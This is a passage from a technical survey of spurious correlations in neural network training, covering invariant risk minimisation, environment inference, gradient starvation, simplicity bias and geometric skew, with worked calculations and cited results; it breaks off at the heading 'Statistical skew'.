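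|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (oracle) | no | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| ERM | no | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| IRM | yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | no | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| LfF | no | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |

As expected, ERM, EIIL and LfF each have nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets, because the datasets are the same without environment labels. Each method's test accuracy differs by more than 49 points between the datasets, and each fails on one of them. Only IRM does reasonably well on both, and its training accuracies differ because it relies on shape in one and colour in the other.

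The pooled probabilities explain why EIIL went from 67.2% to 17.8%. EIIL searches for the division of the data that makes its ordinary model's predictions least stable. That model mostly follows colour, so EIIL divides the examples by whether colour matches the label. Colour's agreement rate is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Shape's agreement rate is 0.6375/0.85 = 0.75 in the first and 0.1125/0.15 = 0.75 in the second, so shape looks stable. If the ordinary model had followed shape, the same step would have given colour an agreement rate of 0.85 in both environments, and colour would have looked stable.

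The artificial environments are based on the assumption that the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature, so they add no evidence about which feature is spurious. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the data ideally requires knowing the spurious feature in advance, or having a model that already extracts it.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem rules out a method that works in every possible world, but a method could still work on real problems if it has a built-in preference, or inductive bias, that suits them. Lin and colleagues believe that such biases explain why EIIL, LfF and similar methods have improved results. EIIL, for instance, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18% over ERM without any group labels.

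Several of these methods treat whatever feature is easiest to learn as suspect. Nam and colleagues tested when this is justified, using coloured digits in which colour and digit went together in 99% of training images. When the task was to name the digit, ordinary training reached 50.34% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 96.41% after training on balanced data. When the task was to name the colour, ordinary training reached 99.97%. Discouraging the model from relying on colour would therefore have helped with the first task but could only have done harm with the second. Most people who build image classifiers care about objects rather than colours or backgrounds, so treating the easiest feature as suspect may often be right. But whether it is right depends on the task, which they have to know from somewhere other than the training run.

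A similar debate concerns "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does well on every problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) replies that real datasets are highly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce much of their structure, and that neural networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions. One method can therefore work well on a wide range of real problems. This explains well how networks find shared patterns at all, because random labels can't be compressed. It does less to separate core features from spurious ones, because the pooled data of the shape and colour worlds are equally compressible, and a bias towards simple functions would lead to the same choice in both.

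Another approach is to rule out the troublesome pairs of worlds by assumption. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar impossibility for graphs, such as molecules represented as networks of atoms. They then assume that core and spurious features differ in how strongly they are related to the label in every training environment, and state that this resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*.

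The assumption doesn't seem to show which feature is spurious, because both worlds satisfy it. Colour is the stronger feature in every environment of both the shape world (0.80 and 0.90 against 0.75) and the colour world (0.85 against 0.80 and 0.70). The method that Chen and colleagues built on this assumption averaged 79.21% on four synthetic datasets, against 67.18% for the next best method. The core feature was stronger in two of these datasets and the spurious feature in the other two. However, no dataset was the mirror image of another, so the experiments didn't test the case the theorem is about.

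### Environment labels and invariant risk minimisation

Environment labels are enough to tell the shape and colour worlds apart. In the shape world, shape's agreement rate is 0.75 in both environments, while colour's changes from 0.80 to 0.90. In the colour world, colour's rate is 0.85 in both environments, while shape's changes from 0.80 to 0.70. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) similarly argues that, in data from different hospitals or recording devices, causal and spurious features may look equally important within one environment, but a model's reliance on the spurious ones becomes unstable when several environments are compared.

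The training method has to use the environment labels in the right way. Minimising the loss in whichever training environment is worst would favour colour in the shape world, because the colour rule is 80% accurate in its worst environment and the shape rule only 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the solution to such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses, so this approach has much the same weakness as ERM.

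IRM looks for consistency instead. The network is treated as two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a classifier on top, which turns them into a prediction. The aim is a representation for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Solving this exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and multiply it by a single number $w$, fixed at 1. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the practical version is

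$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[\,R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The derivative is zero when making all predictions more confident, or less confident, would not lower the loss in that environment. The number $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

In the shape world, a model that uses only colour and minimises the pooled log-loss outputs +1.73 or −1.73, which corresponds to 85% confidence. If colour's agreement rate in an environment is $a$, the derivative there is $1.73 \times (0.85 - a)$. That is +0.087 in environment 1, where the model is overconfident, and −0.087 in environment 2, where it is underconfident. ERM averages the two derivatives to zero, so it leaves the model unchanged. The IRM penalty squares them first, so they can't cancel. A model that uses only shape is 75% confident and 75% accurate in both environments,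 so its penalty is zero.

The colour model still has the lower loss, so the shape model scores better only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 19, where the penalty outweighs the difference in loss. In the colour world, the colour model has the lower loss and no penalty, so it scores better for any $\lambda$.

On the original Colored MNIST, IRM scored 66.9% in the test environment, about 50 points above ERM, but 70.8% in the training environments, about 17 points below ERM. Giving up a spurious feature lowers accuracy wherever that feature still predicts the label. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with cows and camels. Ignoring the background is best if the backgrounds are reversed, but it discards useful information if most cows in the new setting still stand on grass.

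Environment labels provide the necessary information, but IRM doesn't always extract it. Creager and colleagues cite a proof that, for some nonlinear data, IRM's penalty has several optima, including models that rely on unstable features. They also cite a careful comparison on image classification tasks in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ERM.

### Auxiliary variables and prior knowledge

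Developers often lack environment labels but have other information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, uses this information, which they call $Z$. It searches for the division of the examples by $Z$ that makes the model's predictions least consistent across groups, and trains the model to be consistent even across those groups.

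ZIN resembles EIIL, but it can divide the data only by $Z$, whereas EIIL can assign each example to an environment individually, based on its input and label. Under some technical assumptions, the paper proves that ZIN finds the core features if $Z$ meets two conditions, and that it can fail if either is violated. The first is that once the core features are known, no division by $Z$ adds information about the label. The second is that for every spurious feature, some division by $Z$ changes its relation to the label. EIIL's divisions violate the first condition because they depend on the label itself.

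In a simulation, a core feature matched the label 90% of the time, while a spurious feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN, given only the time of each example, scored 85.36% in the worst of four test environments. IRM with the true environment labels scored 85.47%, ERM 57.31% and EIIL 16.80%.

The choice of $Z$ mattered more on real photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to detect smiles after training on data where smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN received annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. Its worst test accuracy was 47.62% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, and 67.27% with seven. IRM, whose environments came from the gender annotation, reached 75.03%.

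Choosing $Z$ takes some knowledge of how the data arose. For land cover classification from satellite data, location worked better than climate as $Z$ (66.06% against 62.50% on a continent absent from training). Lin and colleagues say this is because climate directly helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. Chen and colleagues point out that developers can't verify these conditions from the data without more assumptions.

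Direct knowledge of the spurious feature is simpler to use. A developer who knows that colour is irrelevant to the task can convert the digits to grey and train with ERM. The oracle does this and has the best test accuracy on both datasets. In the colour world, the same conversion would remove the core feature.

### How much the environments must differ

Environment labels help only if the spurious relation changes between environments. If colour's agreement rate were 0.85 in both environments of the shape world, both features would look stable. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, for this reason, two random halves of one dataset are useless as environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* studies the intermediate case.

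 In its simulations (2025), the core features became harder to identify as the two training environments grew more alike.

Adding an environment can show which features are stable when the existing environments do not. In a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left two candidate sets of stable features, and a third environment ruled one out. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which the stable set is unique. One condition is that spurious features must not exactly compensate for a core feature that the model leaves out.

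Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how the amount of data needed depends on the difference between environments. They measure that difference with a number $\gamma$. Roughly, hold the core features fixed, calculate the average of each spurious feature in each environment, and take the largest gap between environments. In their main model, each spurious feature is the label times a strength that varies by environment, plus random noise. If the strengths are the same everywhere, no amount of data can identify the core features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

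$$\frac{k\,(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the input, $k$ is the number that are core, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving the difference between environments quadruples the data needed, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones.

The formula applies to linear models with normally distributed data. It also requires the environments to vary every spurious direction between them, which takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, or 17 if 4 of 20 dimensions are core. The paper's simulations used four environments, in an easier setting where each input coordinate was either core or spurious. In these simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly identified from 20%, about what random selection would achieve, to 100%.

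The paper's results on real images are weaker evidence. From the "low diversity" to the "high diversity" setting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% to 86% for IRM, but it also rose from 68% to 84% for ERM, which doesn't use environment labels. The high-diversity setting removed the shared correlation between bird and background, which would help any method.

### When the data suffice but the computation may not

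Even with enough data from sufficiently different environments, finding the stable features may take too long. The direct approach is to check every combination of features for whether it predicts the label in the same way across environments. With 20 features there are about a million combinations, and with 100 there are about $10^{30}$.

Gu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even decide in every case whether some non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression weights in two environments. This holds even when the problem is linear and all the correlations are known exactly, as if the data were unlimited. The task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution, but this remains unproved. Finding the most accurate linear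 predictor, by contrast, takes only routine algebra.

Zhou and colleagues add a result for finite samples. They construct problems with a single core direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate amount of data. No fast algorithm can find it, assuming that it is hard to recover a predictive combination of a few features hidden among many. The paper motivates this assumption with related problems that researchers believe to be hard, but does not derive it from them.

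The construction also limits what the result shows about spurious features. Its one deliberately spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The hard part is finding the hidden core direction.

Both hardness results concern the worst case, and both papers describe conditions under which fast methods succeed. The simplest condition is that every spurious feature's correlation with the label changes noticeably between environments, while every core feature's correlation stays the same. A developer can then tell the two kinds apart by comparing each feature's correlation across environments. Zhou and colleagues judge that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition.

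For images, the developer first needs a list of features to compare. Zhou and colleagues take their features from the last hidden layer of a network trained by ERM, so they can compare only features that the network has already learned.

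## Which feature is learned first, and how it slows the others

A network trained by ERM does not learn every useful feature in its training data, and it learns some long before others. The order depends largely on how strongly a feature shows in the input, how hard it is to compute and how often it agrees with the label. Whether a feature is core or spurious has no effect of its own. But spurious features such as colours and backgrounds are often strong and easy to compute, so a network may well learn them first and then learn the others more slowly.

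### Doubling the scale of a spurious feature

The logistic regression in the first section coded every feature as +1 or −1. A perfect core feature received a first pull of 0.5, and a spurious feature with an agreement rate of 0.9 received 0.4. Coding the spurious feature as +2 or −2 instead, with the core feature unchanged, is roughly like showing a small bird in front of a background that fills most of the picture.

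Doubling the spurious feature's scale quadruples its contribution to the output after one step of size 1, from 0.4 to 1.6. The core feature contributes 0.5. The pull on the spurious weight is half the average of label times feature, so it doubles to 0.8, and the model then multiplies that weight by a feature that is also twice as large.

The score, which is the model's output times the correct label, is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 for majority examples and 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1 for minority examples, so the model misclassifies every minority example. At the original scale, the minority score would have been 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the model would have classified them all correctly.

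The second step is where the spurious feature begins to slow the core one. Each example's pull is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{\text{score}})$, which started at 0.5 for all examples. It is now 0.109 for majority examples, which the model already gets right, and 0.750 for minority examples. The average pull on the core weight is

$$0.9 \times 0.109 + 0.1 \times 0.750 = 0.173.$$

Without the spurious feature, it would have been 0.378. The table continues the calculation with further steps of size 1.

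| Step | Core weight if trained alone | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority score | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.10 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 2.37 | −1.02 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 2.53 | −0.88 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 2.75 | −0.57 |
| 9 | 2.16 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 3.02 | 0.01 |

The core weight takes nine steps to pass 1.5, compared with five when it is trained alone. The minority examples stay misclassified for the first eight steps. The spurious weight peaks after the third step, and from then on the minority examples push it down harder than the well-fitted majority examples push it up.

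A developer could avoid this in logistic regression by putting all inputs on the same scale, but nobody directly sets the scales of the features inside a deep network.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of slowdown. In its model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. Once the network detects the common feature, the gradient for the rarer one shrinks, so the network learns that feature slowly or fails to learn it properly.

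Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a more general theory. They illustrated it with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to the data. Training for longer, adding weight decay and changing the optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

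Their theorem applies to networks so wide that the weights barely move during training, which makes the output approximately a linear function of the weights. In this setting, they define features with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent directions ranked by strength. The matrix in question holds the derivative of each example's output with respect to each weight, multiplied by the example's label. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ measures how strongly the outputs of the fully trained network respond to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

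$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when making $i$ stronger reduces the network's final response to $j$, even though $j$ has not changed. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one in two-class problems with the usual log-loss, as long as the features overlap slightly in the examples. If the features appeared in separate examples, learning one would not affect the other. The theorem concerns the end of training with weight decay, so starvation can reduce the network's final use of a feature as well as delay its learning.

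Starvation can also protect a core feature. Suppose the core feature in the worked example has the doubled scale and the spurious feature keeps the original scale. After one step, the pull on the spurious weight falls from 0.4 to 0.06. Without the core feature, it would have fallen only to 0.30. Pezeshki and colleagues note that if the dominant feature is the same in training and in use, starvation keeps the network from overfitting to weaker features.

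They also propose spectral decoupling, a remedy that replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. The penalty stops the strong feature from making the network very confident, so the examples that feature can classify still provide some gradient for learning other features. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary between the crescents.

### Simplicity bias

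Two features can be equally strong and equally predictive but differ in how hard they are to compute. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this difficulty by counting the straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from a feature. If a feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range, it needs four.

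Their best-known dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks two pictures into one image. Images of the first class show a handwritten 0 and a car, and images of the second show a handwritten 1 and a truck. Each half predicts the label on its own, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles. The training set contains 50,000 such images.

To find out which half of the image a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image, so that half no longer carried information about the label. Randomising the digits reduced performance to chance, while randomising the vehicles made almost no difference. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, fixed this reliance on the digits.

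In one synthetic dataset, networks relied on the simplest feature even though it could give at most 95% accuracy and each of the harder features could give 100%. In such a case, simplicity bias lowers accuracy even on new data from the same source.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with a small four-layer network. Swapping the two digits while keeping the labels raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping cars and trucks had no effect. Training with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent gradient directions, did not get the network to use the vehicles either.

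A further experiment shows that the digits were keeping the network from learning another feature. After each training run, Yunis identified the strongest directions in each layer's weights and barred the next run from using them. In the first run, the two strongest directions in the first layer detected digits. In later runs, swapping cars and trucks produced an error rate above 70%, so the network now depended on the vehicles. But the method did not scale to larger networks trained on ImageNet. When their features were used for a different image task, combining networks trained this way gave 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for combining ordinary networks.

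Both halves of an MNIST-CIFAR image predict the label perfectly, and neither is spurious until someone specifies how the data will change. These experiments therefore show which half a network relies on more, but not that networks rely more on spurious features.

"Simple" also needs a definition that does not depend on what networks learn first, or the claim that networks learn simple features first is circular. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier work lacked even a general definition of a feature and therefore used partly artificial datasets such as MNIST-CIFAR. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

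### Varying difficulty and agreement rate separately

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built data that let them set the difficulty of each feature and the agreement rate independently. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some of these numbers and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a function of others and matches the label at the chosen agreement rate. The remaining numbers are random.

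They used two families of functions. A parity function multiplies its inputs together, so its value depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Someone who knows all but one of the inputs still knows nothing about the result, and the cost of learning a parity grows exponentially with its degree, the number of inputs involved. A staircase function takes the sign of a sum such as

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$$

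Here a network can learn the first term, then use it to learn the second, and so on. The computation required grows only polynomially with the degree. Qiu and colleagues consider this step-by-step structure closer to learning from real data.

In one experiment, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units trained on a continuous supply of new examples. Training time was measured until the network reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even those nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The rate at which the spurious and core features agreed made little difference up to about 0.8. Above that, training time rose steeply, although the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 0.99.

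One explanation they suggest for the threshold is that a spurious feature gets a stronger initial pull than the core feature only if its agreement rate is high enough. They derive the initial pull for parities from a simplified starting point. With 21 inputs, a spurious parity of degree 4, a core parity of degree 10 and an agreement rate of 0.9, their formula makes the pull on the spurious inputs about 16 times as strong as on the core inputs. But in this setup the spurious pull is stronger at any agreement rate above about 0.52, so this explanation can't account for a threshold near 0.8.

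Another of their results fits the threshold better. Suppose part of the network has learned the spurious feature and is as confident in it as the data justify. With agreement rate $a$, it assigns probability $a$ to the label that the spurious feature points to. Majority examples make up a share $a$ of the data and each has a remaining pull proportional to $1-a$. Minority examples make up a share $1-a$ and each has a remaining pull proportional to $a$. The total pull on the core feature is

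$$a(1-a) + (1-a)a = 2a(1-a),$$

compared with $\frac12$ if there were no spurious feature. The ratio is $4a(1-a)$.

| Agreement rate | Pull on the core feature, relative to no spurious feature | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 1 | 0 | no learning |

The slowdown is slight up to 0.8 and severe beyond 0.95, without any sudden change in what the network is doing. With $a = 0.9$, the formula gives 0.18, which is close to the worked example, where the pull on the core weight fell to 0.173 after one step.

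Minority examples supply half of the remaining pull at every agreement rate below 1, however few they are. In Waterbirds, 5% of the images would supply that half. At an agreement rate of 1 there are no minority examples, so once a network is confident in the spurious feature, nothing pushes it to learn anything else. MNIST-CIFAR has an agreement rate of 1, which explains why the effect was so extreme there.

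The finding that networks eventually learn the core feature relies on an unlimited supply of new examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples, many runs never learned the core feature well, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. This is probably because a network can memorise the exceptions in a fixed dataset, after which they no longer help it learn the core feature.

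The starting weights also affect what counts as easy. On a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digits matched the label 95% of the time, the easiest spurious images did the most harm to a network trained from scratch. When the same network was pretrained on ImageNet, how easy the images were made little difference. On Waterbirds, a network trained from scratch did not learn the birds at all.

### Learning together and in separate parts of the network

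In the parity experiments, the network first followed the spurious feature completely and learned the core feature later. With staircase functions, it learned both at the same time, because the early steps of the core function are no harder than those of the spurious one. Some debiasing methods assume that the network learns the spurious feature first, which was not true for the staircase functions.

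In both cases, the hidden units divided into two groups. Some had large weights on the spurious inputs early in training and kept them. The others had small weights on the spurious inputs and gradually developed large weights on the core inputs. In image networks, Qiu and colleagues identified the groups by refitting only the last layer, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. On Waterbirds, 135 units mattered for predicting the bird and 72 for predicting the background, with only 6 in both groups.

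Because the core feature has its own units, learning it does not overwrite the spurious feature. At high agreement rates, the spurious units kept their weights even after long training and with weight decay. At an agreement rate of about 0.6, these weights gradually shrank as the network learned the core feature.

The loss function explains much of this. Suppose the core units add an amount $\gamma_c$ to the score of every example, and the spurious units add $\gamma_s$ on majority examples and subtract it on minority examples. The average loss is

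$$a \log\left(1 + e^{-(\gamma_c + \gamma_s)}\right) + (1-a)\log\left(1 + e^{-(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)}\right).$$

When the core units contribute nothing, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, or 2.20 for an agreement rate of 0.9. As $\gamma_c$ becomes very large, the best value falls to half of that, 1.10, but no further. The core contribution can keep growing, so the spurious part has less and less effect on ordinary predictions. But removing it would still raise the loss, because the spurious feature makes the model slightly more confident on nine examples out of ten.

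### Following one network from start to finish

The calculations so far either cover single moments in training or assume that one feature has already been learned. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) mathematically analyse a complete training run of a two-layer network. They train both layers together with ordinary SGD, using new examples at every step.

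Each example has $d$ inputs, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, which sets the label to +1 when they differ and −1 when they are the same. Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own. The third input is the spurious feature, which equals the label in most examples. The remaining inputs are random. The network can use the spurious feature by reading one input, but it must combine two to use the core feature.

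Each hidden unit has a weight for every input and one output weight, which determines whether the unit raises or lowers the network's output. The proof divides training into three phases.

1. **Sign alignment.** In a very short first phase, units that raise the output acquire a positive weight on the spurious input, and units that lower it acquire a negative one. Some units start with the wrong sign, and SGD pushes their spurious weight through zero to the other side. From then on, every unit that responds to an example moves the output in the direction the spurious feature indicates.

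2. **Exponential growth.** The spurious weight now grows in proportion to its size. So does the weight on the core feature, at a similar rate, but each step also adds a fixed amount, and this amount is smaller for the core feature by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 inputs, that is about a hundredfold, ignoring logarithmic factors. The spurious feature gets ahead through this head start, as it has not yet begun to hold back the core feature. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the spurious input almost entirely.

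3. **Suppression.** The third phase takes up most of the training run. Let $\gamma$ be the average score of majority examples, so that the network's confidence on them is $\psi(\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$. With agreement rate $a$ and step size $\eta$, the spurious weight $w_s$ changes at each step by approximately

$$\eta\, w_s\,\bigl(a - \psi(\gamma)\bigr).$$

The spurious weight therefore keeps growing, but more and more slowly, until the network is as confident as the agreement rate justifies. The core feature's growth rate falls roughly in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$. This is again gradient starvation, derived here for a network that learns its own features, unlike the wide networks in the earlier theorem.

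Glasgow had earlier proved that the same kind of network learns XOR from a number of examples only slightly larger than $d$ when there is no spurious input. LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem shows that, when the spurious input is present, the network still relies on it even after about that much training. As $d$ grows, with probability tending to 1, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group, where the two features disagree.

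The theorem assumes that the minority share becomes much smaller than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. The proof needs this assumption only in the third phase, when $e^{-\gamma}$ falls to about $1/\log d$. If the share were larger, the minority examples would start to push the spurious weight back down. The share does not have to shrink quickly, because $\log d$ grows slowly and is only about 14 when $d$ is a million. Still, any fixed share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, violates the assumption once $d$ is large enough.

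The paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature when the minority share is fixed. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority share, the spurious weights first grew and then shrank, and several units learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units specialised in XOR and others in the spurious input, which the network never fully forgot. Qiu and colleagues had found the same separation.

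LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculate when the core feature overtakes the spurious one in an idealised model with a single hidden unit. They start it at the point where the spurious weight has stopped growing. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2a(1-a)\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The factor $2a(1-a)$ is the reduced pull from the previous calculation. If the core weight starts at 0.01 and the step size is 0.05, the core feature overtakes the spurious one after about 250 steps for an agreement rate of 0.9, 1,200 for 0.99 and 8,100 for 0.999. The number of steps is finite for any agreement rate below 1, but grows without limit as the rate approaches 1. A network that still relies on a spurious feature may therefore not have trained for long enough.

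This part is less secure than the theorem because it ignores how the growing core weight affects the scores, and a full analysis of a network with many units remains open. Both parts assume one core feature, one spurious feature and new examples at every step, so they don't cover memorised exceptions.

### A preference that changes sides

The feature or group that a network favours can also change more than once during training. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a teacher-student model, where a fixed rule (the teacher) produces the labels and the model being trained (the student) learns to reproduce that rule. The student is linear and is trained with squared error on examples from two clusters, each with its own centre.

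In the spurious-correlation version, both clusters have the same teacher, but one contains mostly positive labels and the other mostly negative ones. The student can therefore get most examples right just by telling the clusters apart. For a model with very many inputs, Jain and colleagues solve the equations of training exactly and find two timescales:

$$\tau_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{1}{\eta\,(v + \Delta)}, \qquad \tau_{\text{core}} = \frac{1}{\eta\,\Delta}.$$

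Here $v$ is the scaled squared distance of each cluster's centre from the origin, $\Delta$ is the variance within the clusters, and $\eta$ sets the learning rate. The spurious timescale is always shorter. In the paper's example, $v$ is 16, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and knowing the cluster is enough to classify 90% of examples correctly. The student aligns with the spurious direction about 160 times faster than with the teacher. Later it turns away from the spurious direction and matches the teacher almost perfectly.

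The squared distance in the formula corresponds to the fourfold effect in the worked example. Doubling the clusters' distance from the origin quadruples $v$, so the student moves towards a more prominent spurious feature much sooner. The greater distance does not change the student's final rule here, because the teacher's rule fits every example and new examples keep arriving.

The changes are more complicated when the two clusters have slightly different teachers. A linear student can't fit both perfectly, so it fits one group better than the other. When both clusters are centred on the origin, the student first learns the group with the larger variance. If the learning rate is small, it eventually fits better whichever group has the larger product of data share and standard deviation. A large group with low variance can therefore have the higher error early in training but the lower error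 at the end.

Moving the centres apart adds an earlier phase, driven by the spurious correlation. In one example, the first group had 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, while the second had 25% and a variance of 0.5. The student favoured the first group, then the second, then the first again.

Jain and colleagues found similar reversals in small nonlinear networks trained on real images. They trained a two-layer network to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated, with the digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. By varying each group's size, contrast and mix of labels, they produced both single and double reversals, averaged over 100 runs. On CIFAR-10, the network first favoured the group with brighter images and later switched to the other group if that group was large enough. The curves for different group sizes were almost identical for most of training, so an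 early checkpoint would not have shown which group the finished network would favour.

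## Why reliance on the shortcut persists, and what shifts it

Networks that have learned the core feature often keep some weight on the spurious one. This makes sense when the core feature is sometimes wrong or hard to compute, because the shortcut then helps the network predict the label. But networks also keep using a shortcut when the core feature is simple and always right.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using deliberately easy tasks. A linear model can predict every label from the core features, whose distribution stays the same at test time. The spurious feature takes only two values, sometimes disagrees with the label, and is unrelated to the core features within each class.

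The simplest such task has two features with values +1 or −1: a core feature that always equals the label and a spurious feature that usually does. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent with log-loss gradually approaches the largest-margin classifier. Up to scale, this is the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Majority examples, where the two features agree, require $w_c + w_s \ge 1$, and minority examples, where they disagree, require $w_c - w_s \ge 1$, so the smallest weights are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. The agreement rate doesn't affect this solution as long as there are some minority examples.

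In theory, then, the model should end up ignoring the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why trained models don't, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew

Real core features vary in strength. Some birds are blurred or half hidden, for example. Suppose that the core feature times the label is at least 0.25 in the majority group and at least 1 in the minority group (these numbers are invented), while the background is still +1 or −1. A rule that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 4 to give the hardest majority example a score of 1. A rule that uses both features can classify the majority partly by background. The hardest example in each group then requires

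$$0.25\,w_c + w_s \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_c - w_s \ge 1.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are $w_c = 1.6$ and $w_s = 0.6$. Their squares sum to 2.92, compared with 16 for the core-only rule. Both rules classify every training example correctly, but gradient descent moves towards the one with smaller weights. If the hardest kind of majority example appears with its background reversed, its score is $0.25 \times 1.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and the model misclassifies it.

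Geometric skew means that fitting the minority group alone takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set. The minority group tends to be easier to fit because it is small. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit the core features grew with the number of examples. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases, but they do not prove this.

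Let $r$ be the length of the shortest core-only weight vector that fits the minority group, divided by the length of the shortest one that fits all the data. For a spurious feature coded +1 or −1, they prove that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

In the invented example, $r$ is 0.25, so the theorem only bounds the spurious weight $w_s$ between 0 and 3. The bounds are more informative at the extremes. As the agreement rate approaches 1, the minority group vanishes, $r$ falls towards 0 and the lower bound rises to 1. Reversing a feature with a weight of 1 lowers a score by 2, turning a correct score of 1 into an incorrect −1. As the agreement rate approaches 0.5, $r$ rises towards 1 and $w_s$ must shrink towards 0.

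Tests on images fit this account. The more often the spurious feature had matched the label in training, the worse a maximum-margin classifier for MNIST digits did when that feature was reversed at test time. A ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at least 10 percentage points when a coloured line in each picture stopped matching the class.

### Statistical skew

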